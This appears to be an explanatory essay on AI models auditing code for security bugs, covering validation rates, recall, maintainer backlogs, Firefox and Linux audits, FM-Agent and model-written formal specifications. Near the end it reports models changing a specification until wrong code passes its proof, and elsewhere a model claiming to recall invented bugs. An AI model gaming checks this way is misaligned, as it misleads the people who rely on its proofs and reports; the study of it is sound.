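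However, some of this progress could come from memory. All 21 bugs were public, so a newer model may have learned about them during training. To test this, the researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 recalled three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven made public later.

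Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model. Of those nine, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so the newer models are better even without detectable help from memory. But Mythos 5.2 found a larger share of the other twelve bugs (ten, or 83%) than of these nine (56%), so its overall score of 15 out of 21 may overstate how well it would do on new bugs.

Memory may explain that difference, but the twelve bugs may also be easier to find. Opus 4.5 recalled none of the 21 bugs, yet it found four of the same twelve and only one of the nine. The recall test could also miss some memories, because a model might fail to remember a bug when asked about it but recognise it on seeing the code. Testing models on unpublished bugs would better rule out memory.

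The runs also found 316 distinct bugs beyond the 21, all in older versions of the projects. A model, rather than a person, verified these and removed the duplicates. Anthropic says that developers had already fixed or already knew of 189, and that it was reporting the remaining 127. It is reassuring that about 60% of the extra findings matched problems the developers had recognised independently. But the extra bugs also make the benchmark harder to interpret, because a run that missed its target could have found several other real bugs and still scored zero.

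### What a validation rate measures

Because agents report so many vulnerabilities, someone has to check whether they are real. Anthropic hired outside security firms to check those from its open-source scan. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and the firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. They confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%, Help Net Security reports. By 2 November, Anthropic listed 37,966 candidates, including those from other Claude models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

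These figures settle part of an early dispute. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities from 198 manual reviews. With about 6,000 confirmed findings, the sample is no longer small, but it is still selected. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or severe, and the software security company Echo, which compiled the May figures, warns that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be random, so the other 31,590 candidates may be less accurate.

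The share of confirmed findings was much lower in a study of networking software by the security company Forescout. Automated analysis produced 312 distinct candidates, and the researchers confirmed 99 of them, or 32%, Help Net Security reports. The analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80. The two scans used different methods on different software, so their results can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that 94% is not typical of AI audits.

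Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers will probably never fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. A valid finding can also have the wrong severity rating. The firms agreed exactly with Claude's rating for 88% of the 1,868 findings that both had rated, but for only 170 (56%) of the 302 that Claude rated critical. In an earlier comparison with maintainers' ratings and independent scores, only one of eight "critical" ratings held up. Severity depends on how people deploy the software and what access an attacker already has, and source code often doesn't contain that information.

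Above all, the validation rate measures false alarms but not recall, the share of existing bugs that the audit finds. The 1,726 findings confirmed in May would be 86% of the bugs if the scanned projects contained 2,000, but about 3% if they contained 50,000. The validation rate would be 90.8% in both cases. An auditor could raise the rate by reporting only the most obvious bugs, but this would lower recall.

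GitHub reports the two measures separately for its review tool. About 75% of the comments from the middle setting pointed to real issues, and GitHub estimated that this setting caught 61% of the issues in its tests. The most thorough setting, which uses eight reviewers across three models, caught an estimated 67% at a median cost of $7.90 per review. The cheapest caught an estimated 57% at $0.19, so spending about 40 times as much raised estimated recall by ten percentage points. These tests covered small proposed changes, where the reviewer knows which lines are new. Reviewers in a full audit don't have that information, and recall also tends to fall as the codebase grows.

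### How rare bugs lead to many false alarms

A detector that rarely misjudges a function can still produce mostly false reports, because sound code is much more common than faulty code. Suppose 40 of a codebase's 20,000 functions contain a security bug. An agent checks every function, flagging 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 36 faulty functions and about 400 sound ones.

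The agent flags 36 of the 40 faulty functions and 2% of the 19,960 sound ones, or about 399. The maintainers receive 435 reports, of which 36, or about 8%, are real. If each report takes an hour to check, checking them all takes nearly 11 working weeks.

In general, if b is the share of functions with a bug, r the share of those that the agent flags, and f the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags, then the share of valid reports is

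rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When b is very small, f affects the share of valid reports far more than r does. Increasing r from 90% to 100% in the example finds four more real bugs but leaves that share below 10%. For 94% of reports to be valid, the agent could raise only about two false alarms in the entire codebase, or one for every 9,000 sound functions. Careful reading alone is unlikely to be that reliable, which is why the test input and the independent check matter.

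If these later stages reject 99% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones, about 32 real reports and 4 false ones remain. Nearly 90% of the reports are then valid, and checking them takes less than a week. But the audit then finds 81% of the bugs instead of 90%. Where a missed bug would be disastrous, the auditors may prefer to keep the less certain reports and pay people to check them.

The share of false reports also rises as the code improves. If the maintainers fix the 36 bugs flagged in the first pass and run the same agent again without the later checks, it will flag three or four of the remaining bugs and about 400 sound functions, so fewer than 1% of its reports will be real. A tool that works well on neglected software may therefore be a nuisance on software that experts have already searched thoroughly.

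Anyone can now use AI to search for bugs and report the results without checking them. CyberScoop reports that open-source maintainers have been contending with a wave of low-quality, AI-generated bug reports. Maintainers have to read the code to refute a false report, even though sending it may have taken almost no effort. In one of Anthropic's bug-finding projects, by contrast, three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, at an average of one hour per bug, and the team dropped any bug that even one of them doubted. The researchers then checked the remaining bugs themselves before filing a report. At an hour each, one person would need more than 17 years to review the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms have not reviewed.

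### The repair backlog

After a bug is confirmed, someone still has to fix it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches, about 12% of the total disclosed. Fewer patches may be in use, since users have to install them.

The backlog of unfixed reports has been growing. In May, the totals were 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Over the following 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. This projection is pessimistic because many reports are recent and patches take time.

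Most of these reports did not go through the independent check behind the 94.2% figure. The outside firms had reviewed 1,862 of the findings that Anthropic disclosed, and Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, noting that they may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The firms have also confirmed thousands of findings that Anthropic has not yet disclosed. Some duplicate earlier reports, but Anthropic says limited capacity is delaying many others.

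The low number of patches has also made some people doubt the findings. Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. In the discussion at Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), there was a complaint that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that something about the data seemed fishy. The validation figures make it unlikely that most of the reviewed findings were false. A shortage of people is a simpler explanation for the low number of patches, although some maintainers may also have decided that certain bugs were not worth fixing.

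Some maintainers have welcomed AI audits. The developers of Symfony, a widely used PHP framework for building websites, asked Anthropic to analyse their code and that of Twig, the related template system. The audit found 19 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's list includes a critical one in Twig that allowed an attacker to inject PHP code. Maintainers who request an audit can explain their threat model beforehand and set aside time for repairs.

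Bug reports can burden maintainers even when they are correct. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, describes sending more than 500 bug reports in a month, after personally checking as many as possible. Maintainers questioned only once whether the behaviour was a bug. SQLite's developers fixed some bugs within 20 minutes, but Keles suspects that they are exhausted and worries about having contributed to the late release of the database PostgreSQL 19. Many of the bugs were old, and perhaps no user had ever encountered them. Keles asks whether fixing such bugs is worth maintainers' time when they could instead work on features that people would use.

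Keles still considers security the best argument for searching for bugs, since attackers may otherwise find them first. But many logic bugs give an attacker nothing useful, and maintainers who treat every bug as urgent may delay more important repairs. It therefore makes sense to fix bugs in trust-critical code first and rank the rest by what an attacker could gain, without relying on the model's own severity rating.

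Companies that own the code they audit can do more to keep up with the findings than people who report bugs to volunteer projects, because they can assign their own engineers to repairs. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though no outside count confirms this number. Even so, 37% of the more than 80 senior US security leaders Echo surveyed said the biggest barrier to making their software supply chains safer was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Echo sells supply-chain security, so it has an interest in the answer.

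Repairs are also harder to check than bugs. A short test shows that a bug exists, but the same bug may have many possible fixes, ranging from one line to several hundred. A hurried developer may block only the input in the report. In the archive library, rejecting names with backslashes would make that test pass, but the same path written another way might still escape the folder. Keles warns that such narrow fixes could lead to an endless series of reports. A better repair would work out each file's final location and write the file only if that location is inside the chosen folder. Agents can draft and test such a patch, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it enforces the right rule without breaking legitimate archives.

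## Why audit coverage falls as a codebase grows

Repairs and validation rates concern only the bugs that an audit found. The number it missed depends on its coverage, which is the share of the code and of the interactions between its parts that it examined well enough to find a bug if there was one. Coverage usually falls as a codebase grows, even if the model and its instructions stay the same. The causes include how models read long texts, the budget, and the structure of large programs. More spending helps a lot with some of these causes but very little with others.

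### More code than a model can read at once

Language models read text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or symbols, and can take in only a limited number at once, called the context window. At about ten tokens a line, 10,000 lines of code take up 100,000 tokens and a million lines take up ten million. A window of one million tokens would hold only a tenth of the million-line codebase and leave no room for the auditing agent's own work. The agent therefore has to choose what to read before it has located the bugs. It may open the files whose names suggest security and never read the helper function that contains the bug.

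Models also miss bugs in code that fits in the context window. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a test on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan, a security researcher, had already found a bug there by hand. In one kind of login, the code frees the memory that holds the user's record, but other code can still use that memory afterwards. This is called a use-after-free, and an attacker who refills the freed memory can sometimes take control of the program.

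Following the path from an incoming packet to this bug requires reading about 3,300 lines of code. Heelan gave these lines to OpenAI's model o3 100 times and asked it to look for use-after-free bugs. The model found the bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. It also produced 28 false reports. Heelan then gave it about 12,000 lines, which included the code for every command that ksmbd accepts, and it found the same bug in 1 run out of 100.

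If the true success rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only three or four times in a hundred, so the drop is probably real. Its size is much less certain because the estimate is based on a single success. Input length may not fully explain the drop, since the larger input also gave the model more suspicious code to report instead.

While reading the reports from the larger test, Heelan found a previously unknown bug. When a user logs off, ksmbd frees the user's record although a second connection may still be using it. The smaller input could not have revealed this bug because it left out the logoff code. Cutting the input down raises the chance of finding bugs in the code that remains, but makes it impossible to find those that depend on the code left out.

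o3 is an old model by current standards, and Heelan ran it without tools. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the original bug in 3 of 100 runs on the smaller input and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it, so success rates were already changing quickly from model to model. A current agent can open more files and run the code to check whether a suspected bug is real. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to how often it would succeed, but they're useful for working out the consequences of a low success rate.

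An agent that works for hours can also fill its context window many times over. A common solution is for the model to summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary, which inevitably leaves things out. For example, the ksmbd logoff code waits for running requests on its own connection, frees the user's record, and then clears the pointer to it. A summary might shorten this to "waits for running requests, then frees the record and clears the pointer". Without the words "on its own connection", the code appears safe, but a request on another connection can still use the freed record.

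Experts can miss the same detail. Heelan's first repair for the login bug cleared the pointer after freeing the record. This would not have been enough, because a second connection could use the freed record before the pointer was cleared. Heelan realised this only when he read o3's report about the logoff code.

### The cost of repeated runs

A model that finds a bug in only a few runs can still find it reliably if the auditors run it often enough. If p is the chance of finding a particular bug in one run, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

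1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Heelan's smaller test had an input of about 27,000 tokens and a success rate of 8%. At that rate, the auditors would need 36 runs, or roughly 1 million tokens, for a 95% chance of finding the bug. The larger test had an input of about 100,000 tokens and a success rate of 1%, so they would need 299 runs, or roughly 30 million tokens. The larger input is nearly four times as long, but finding the bug in it takes about thirty times as many tokens.

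The second total is very rough. With one success in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5%, so the number of runs needed could range from about 50 to more than 10,000. The comparison also favors the smaller input, because Heelan already knew which part of the code contained the bug. An auditor who didn't know would have to search every part. If covering ksmbd took 20 inputs of this size, 36 runs on each would use about 19 million tokens, which is only modestly fewer than 30 million.

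More runs also produce more false reports. At the rates in the smaller test, 36 runs would produce about three correct reports and ten false ones. Heelan estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50 for the search that found the logoff bug. Repeating runs therefore only makes sense with an automatic check that can discard most of the false reports.

The same formula shows why a fixed budget buys less coverage in a larger codebase. Suppose an agent has an 8% chance of finding a given bug each time it examines the right file, and the budget is enough to examine every file in a 100,000-line codebase 40 times. The agent then has about a 96% chance of finding the bug. In a million-line codebase, the same budget pays for only four passes, and the chance drops to 28% even though the agent is just as capable.

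Raising the budget in proportion to the code would solve this problem if every bug had a reasonable chance of being noticed, but some may have almost none. Suppose an agent has a 16% chance per run of finding each of half the bugs and can't recognise the other half. On average, it finds 8% of the bugs per run, as before, but after 36 runs it has found about 50% of them instead of 95%. More runs of the same model would add almost nothing. If repeated runs keep returning the same bugs, the auditors may have found everything or may have reached the limit of what that model can recognise.

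### Firefox and the supposed size limit

AI audits have found hundreds of security bugs in Firefox, which has millions of lines of code, although Heelan's results might suggest that such audits stop working beyond a few tens of thousands of lines. Heelan advised that o3 had a reasonable chance of helping with problems that fit in fewer than 10,000 lines.

The first large set of AI-found flaws in Firefox came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22, including 14 of high severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). In April 2026, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Its April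 releases fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla credits the increase from 22 to 271 to both better models and a better audit pipeline, so the increase doesn't measure the difference between the two models. Mozilla built the pipeline on top of its fuzzing system after fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported. It had already found many new vulnerabilities by running Opus 4.6 in that pipeline.

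Mozilla's pipeline avoids the size limit by splitting up the work. It runs many agents in parallel on separate virtual machines and tells each one to look for bugs in a particular file. No agent has to read all of Firefox, so a codebase ten times as large needs roughly ten times as many jobs. A model can usefully read only tens of thousands of lines at once, but an audit made up of many small searches can cover far more.

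Even so, finding hundreds of bugs doesn't mean that coverage is high, because a large codebase has more bugs to find. In April, Mozilla wrote that the defects in its software are finite and that developers can finally find them all. About two weeks later, it acknowledged that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs in Firefox. By November, GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model trained for security work, had found 81 more vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that several generations of AI models had already helped harden the browser.

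Some of these 81 bugs may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the April audit. Mozilla has released a new version of Firefox every two weeks since September (Clubic, *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*), so the number of defects can keep growing while developers fix old ones. But if even half of the bugs were already there in April, the earlier audits missed dozens of serious vulnerabilities in one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

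The number of fixes per release doesn't show whether Mozilla is running out of bugs either. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, but Mozilla had begun giving every memory bug found by its own staff a separate identifier instead of grouping them. According to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mozilla's team reported 102 of the bugs, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24. Thirteen of the 167 were sandbox escapes, which let an attacker break out of the restricted process that displays web pages. Mozilla's team found twelve of these, an independent researcher found one and OpenAI found none, although all 41 of OpenAI's bugs were of high severity. Auditors therefore differ in what they find, though OpenAI may not have been looking for sandbox escapes.

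The Firefox results also mostly concern bugs that can be detected automatically. Mozilla assigns its high severity rating based on symptoms such as memory errors, which the tool AddressSanitizer reports while the program runs. Use-after-free bugs made up 97 of the 167 bugs in Firefox 159. An agent looking for such a bug gets a clear signal when it finds one. Logic bugs often give no such signal, and the experiment with 21 known bugs suggests that models often fail to identify the rule that the code breaks. Coverage of logic bugs in Firefox could therefore be much lower than these results imply.

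ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that GPT-6 Cyber flagged 2,308 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and reproduced 1,726 of them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) puts the number reproduced at 1,724. The model developed working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same testing system. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure how many flaws remain. The increase in exploits suggests that even a seemingly thorough search with the earlier model would have given a poor idea of how vulnerable the kernel was.

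### Bugs that span modules

Splitting an audit by file works best for local bugs, which an agent can recognise by reading one part of the program. One of the Firefox bugs involved HTML table cells that stretch over all the remaining rows of their table. Firefox stored the number of rows in a 16-bit field, which can hold values up to 65,535. A table with more rows could bypass the code meant to enforce this limit and overflow the field. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, but it mainly involves a number, a limit and a special case that avoids the limit. The work needed to search for such bugs grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code.

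Other bugs exist only because of how two modules work together. In another Firefox case, a restricted process could send a specially chosen number to the privileged process that controls the browser, which would treat it as a pointer to an object. To find this bug, an agent has to check both what the restricted process can send and how the privileged process will interpret it.

With m modules, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs that might interact in such a way. Twenty modules make 190 pairs, and 200 modules make 19,900, about a hundred times as many. If each module has 5,000 lines, reading all 200 once takes about 10 million tokens. Reading every pair together takes about 2 billion, because each module is read 199 times, once with each of the others. Some bugs arise only when three modules interact, and 200 modules make more than 1.3 million groups of three.

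Most modules do not interact. If each of the 200 modules exchanges data with only ten others, there are 1,000 pairs to examine, and this number grows in proportion to the code. Identifying those pairs is difficult. Function calls are easy to list, but modules can also affect each other through shared memory, files, settings or timing. A 15-year-old bug in Firefox's code for form captions depended on the limit on nested function calls, on properties that a web page had added to an object, and on the part of the browser that frees unused memory. Few people would have thought to examine these together.

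Mozilla's agents found this bug, so a search that starts from one file can evidently reach bugs that span several modules, because the agent can follow the data from one file into the next. Mozilla can count the files its agents scanned, but it can't easily measure what share of the possible interactions between files they examined. It could therefore know that an agent had scanned every file and still know very little about how well the agent had covered those interactions.

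Developers can also make whole groups of interactions harmless. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default in the privileged process. It later saw many attempts to escape this way in the logs of its AI audits, all of which failed because of the change. After a change like this, auditors only have to check that the prototypes are frozen, instead of examining every piece of code that might tamper with them.

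### Estimating how many bugs an audit missed

One way to estimate how many bugs an audit missed is to plant known bugs in a copy of the code, without telling the agents, and see how many they find. Suppose the auditors plant 20 bugs, and the agents find 12 of them along with 45 real ones. The estimated recall is 12/20, or 60%. If the agents also found 60% of the real bugs, the code had 45/0.6 = 75 of them, and the audit missed 30.

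With only 20 planted bugs, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the total between about 56 and 125. Planting more bugs would narrow this range, but the estimate would still be wrong if the planted bugs were easier to find than the real ones. Planted bugs are often local mistakes that are common in a model's training data, such as a deleted length check or a changed comparison. Old bugs from the project's own history are more realistic, although newer models may have memorized them. Calculating recall separately for local bugs and for bugs that span modules would prevent a good result for the first kind from hiding a poor one for the second.

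Benchmarks rely on the same principle, because their designers know which bugs are present. On a new benchmark for website security testing, GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3%, compared with 32% for OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, ETV Bharat reports. Neither number applies to source code audits, but a model that finds hundreds of serious bugs in real software can still miss more than half of those in a test.

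The other method compares two audits of the same code. Suppose audit A finds 40 bugs, audit B finds 30, and 12 bugs appear in both. Audit A therefore found 12 of B's 30 bugs, or 40%. If B's bugs are a fair sample of all the bugs, A found 40% of the total, and the total is 40/0.4 = 100. Together the audits found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different bugs, which leaves an estimated 42 that neither found. In general, if the audits find a and b bugs with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. Biologists use this formula to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

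Chance alone could easily put this estimate off by 30 in either direction, because it depends on only 12 shared bugs. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the audits are independent. Two similar models tend to find the same bugs and miss the same ones. Suppose the code contains another 100 bugs that neither model can detect. The audits would still find 40 and 30 bugs with 12 in common, and the formula would still give a total of 100. But the code would contain 200 bugs, and 142 would remain unfound, not 42. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and this error can't be seen from the results of the two audits.

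Auditors can reduce the problem by making the audits as different as possible, for example by comparing a language model's findings with those of a fuzzer or a human expert. But both audits have to search the same area for the same kinds of bugs. If one concentrates on the network code and the other on the graphics code, they'll have few bugs in common even if each finds nearly everything in its own area, and the estimate will be far too high. Auditors also have to remove false reports first, because two audits are unlikely to produce the same ones, which would also inflate the estimate.

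The audits must also examine the same version, so the formula can't be applied to the series of Firefox audits. Mozilla fixed the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found, which meant GPT-6 Cyber could not find them again. Researchers could instead run GPT-6 Cyber on the source code of Firefox 149 and count how many of the 271 it finds. They would have to check whether the model remembered the bugs whose details Mozilla has published, but the result would still be better evidence of coverage than another count of new bugs.

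### FM-Agent: checking one function at a time

Auditors could write down what every function expects from the functions it calls and then check each function separately, as Dafny does, instead of relying on an agent to move from one module to another. This method suits large codebases because no step requires reading the whole program, but someone has to write thousands of specifications. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes them.

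FM-Agent starts with the program's entry functions and works down through the functions they call. For each function, the model writes a precondition and a postcondition in ordinary English, based mainly on how the calling functions use the result, but also on the function's code and background documents such as the C language standard. FM-Agent can do this in parallel for functions that don't depend on one another.

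The emphasis on callers is meant to keep the specification from copying bugs in the code. CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote, contains a function that decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 letters or symbols. The list leaves out "n", so the function rejects the valid keyword "nullptr". When Claude Code wrote a specification from the function's code alone, it included the faulty list as a requirement, so the function met the specification despite the bug. The specification based on the callers required the function to recognise every keyword in the C standards, which exposed the mistake.

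When several functions call the same function, FM-Agent combines their expectations of it. In principle, it joins the preconditions with "or", because any of the callers may make the call, and the postconditions with "and", because the result must satisfy all of them. Taken literally, this rule can produce a postcondition that no result can meet. For example, if one caller passes positive numbers to a doubling function and expects a positive result, while another passes negative numbers and expects a negative result, the combined postcondition requires a result that is both positive and negative. Ding and colleagues use the rule only as a guide and have the model reconcile the descriptions, which avoids such contradictions but adds a step where the model can make a mistake.

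FM-Agent then checks each function in small blocks. The model works out what must be true after the first block, uses this as the starting point for the next, and continues to the end. If the final result doesn't guarantee the postcondition, FM-Agent records a possible bug. It then tries up to ten times to write an input for the whole program that triggers the bug, and reports the bug only if one attempt succeeds. For the keyword function, a four-line C program that used "nullptr" triggered the bug.

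Ding and colleagues tested FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems that AI agents had written:

| System | What it is | Lines of code | Functions | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor | Machine-learning library | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS | Operating-system kernel | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | Database query engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |

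FM-Agent found more bugs per thousand lines in CCC, the largest system, than in any of the others. This suggests that it remains effective at 143,000 lines, though CCC may have had more bugs to find. The developers had already tested most of these systems, in VibeTensor's case with more than 400 automated tests and a review by several AI agents. Still, bugs are probably easier to find in code that AI agents wrote quickly than in Firefox. Many of the bugs also have little to do with security, such as the 39 in CCC that concerned missing or incorrect error messages.

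A simpler version of FM-Agent found 57 bugs in CCC, compared with 339 for the full version. The simpler version wrote specifications from each function's own code and asked the model directly whether the function met them. Ding and colleagues removed the caller-based specifications and the block-by-block reasoning together, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra computation that the full version uses.

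FM-Agent used about 3.4 billion tokens over about two days in total to examine the four systems. This is about 12,000 tokens per line, over a thousand times what it would take to read each line once. At this rate, a million lines would need about 12 billion tokens. Token use grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code because FM-Agent examines functions and the calls between them instead of every possible pair of modules.

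FM-Agent borrows its structure from formal verification, but it isn't sound. It can approve code that violates its specification, because a language model judges every step and can be wrong. In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of short functions in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If each step were that reliable and errors were independent, a 50-step argument would be free of errors only about half the time. The real steps may also be harder, because the model has to describe what is true for all permitted inputs, whereas the test used specific ones.

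The final test catches only false alarms. If the model flags a correct function as faulty, attempts to trigger a fault will normally fail, and FM-Agent drops the report. FM-Agent never tests the functions that the model approves, so the test cannot catch faults the model missed. Ding and colleagues accept this limitation and do not claim that their system can replace formal verifiers.

FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, in which one thing happens at a time. The ksmbd logoff bug occurs when two connections use the same record at once, although neither calls the other. A specification built from callers' expectations would probably require logging off to free the user's record, and the faulty code meets that requirement.

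## Writing the specification

A proof checker would catch the reasoning errors that FM-Agent's model can make, but it can't check whether the specification states the right requirements. This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an off-the-shelf Anthropic model directs many sub-agents that write proofs in Lean. Out of 600 proof obligations in an industrial benchmark, the system proved 588 and showed that 9 were false. The earlier systems in the comparison had proved at most 3%. On a harder, new set of statements about translated Rust programs, it proved only about half, with 30 minutes for each. For many small functions, though, deciding what to prove now takes more expert effort than proving it.

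### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a developer specifies a sorting routine by requiring only that no element of its output be larger than a later one. A routine that returns an empty list for every input, including [3, 1, 2], provably meets this specification, because an empty list has no elements to compare.

The developer could also require the output to be as long as the input, but then the routine could return [0, 0, 0] for the input [1, 1, 2]. Requiring the same values to appear in both lists rules that out, but the routine could still return [1, 2, 2]. To fix this fully, the developer can require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so that every value occurs equally often in both. For whole numbers, this leaves only one possible output, because the smallest value must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on.

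For other data, the two clauses may still allow more than one result. If a bank sorts payments by date, two payments made on the same day can appear in either order. If a program relies on their order of arrival, the specification needs a third clause to preserve it. Some verification tools prove only that the result is correct if the routine finishes, so a routine that runs forever also passes unless the developer separately requires termination.

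A specification can also allow wrong outputs or cover too few inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification that does both, though the verifier reported no errors. The function it specifies swaps the case of letters and returns other characters unchanged. The specification requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would pass. The precondition also excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly, so the proof doesn't cover them.

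### Standards, security goals, tests and code

For cryptography, a published standard is usually the best starting point. Experts wrote it without looking at the code under review, so it's unlikely to contain the same mistakes. But a standard typically describes an algorithm, and a library also has to store keys, report errors and accept data in pieces. Developers have to specify those parts themselves, and a proof against the standard alone doesn't cover them.

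A security goal, such as "no user can read another user's files", directly specifies what an attacker must not achieve. Checking code against it can therefore expose a design flaw even when the code implements the design correctly. But the goal alone permits useless programs, since a server that refuses every request keeps all files private. A proof of the goal also covers only attacks within the threat model.

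Existing tests record what somebody decided the program should do with particular inputs. A developer can generalise such a decision, or the check inside a fuzz target, into a theorem. But many rules fit the same test. If a test checks that an archive library rejects a file named "../x", the rule could be that no file may end up outside the chosen folder, or that no name may begin with "../", which would still let "a/../../x" escape. Tests can also contain the program's bugs if somebody produced the expected results by saving the program's output. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses tests to check model-written Dafny specifications and reports none that were too weak among the 108 problems it solved.

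The code defines exactly what happens for every input, and a specification that follows it closely is the easiest kind to prove. It is also the most dangerous, because it can turn a bug into a requirement, as happened with the C keyword function that rejected "nullptr". Such a specification is useful when developers rewrite a routine to make it faster, because they can prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one, including any bugs.

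### When a model writes the specification

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models copy bugs in this way. They gave three models the description of a programming-contest problem together with a C program that people had submitted as a solution. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell the models which. Each model wrote a specification, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. The 2,709 attempts on wrong programs ended as follows:

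| Result on a wrong program | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification contains syntax or type errors | 979 | 36% |
| Proof fails, and the specification is faithful | 676 | 25% |
| Proof fails, but the specification is also wrong | 368 | 14% |
| Researchers could not classify the specification | 501 | 18% |
| Proof succeeds because the specification follows the bug | 111 | 4% |
| Proof succeeds because the specification is too weak | 74 | 3% |

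The categories are approximate. The researchers assigned them automatically by running up to 40 tests per specification, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement.

The last two rows matter most for security, because they count the wrong programs that received a valid proof. They make up about 7% of the attempts, while the proof succeeded in only 18% of the attempts on correct programs. If half the programs that a team checks are wrong, then 0.07/(0.07 + 0.18), or more than a quarter, of those that pass will be wrong. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, the share would be about one in eight, or below 2% if only a tenth of the programs are wrong. A proof of a model-written specification that nobody has reviewed is therefore useful evidence, but it provides much less certainty than people expect of a proof.

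GPT-5.5 produced valid proofs for wrong programs less often than the other models, but in 27 of the 33 cases where it did, the specification matched the bug. Letting the models revise their work raised the share of faithful specifications from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse. A failed proof can mean that the code is wrong, but a model may respond by changing the specification until the code passes.

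Hiding the code would prevent this, but Frama-C needs loop invariants as well as the requirement, and a model can't write invariants for a loop it hasn't seen. On correct programs, the success rate dropped to 9% when the models saw only the description and the function's signature. Wang and colleagues also had the models work out the requirement from the description before looking at the code. This alone made almost no difference, but the models could still change the requirement afterwards. It would be safer to freeze the requirement first and let the model add only the invariants.

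*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its system writes a Lean specification from a description before any code exists, tests it, and revises it if a test fails. Of 188 specifications, three were wrong and two were stricter than the task required. The human-written specifications in VERINA, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, did worse, with defects in 16 of 189. Feng and colleagues also reported problems with 18 of the 161 tasks in another benchmark, CLEVER. Writing the specification first probably helped, but the two studies also used different languages and models. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so their figures may understate what those models can do.

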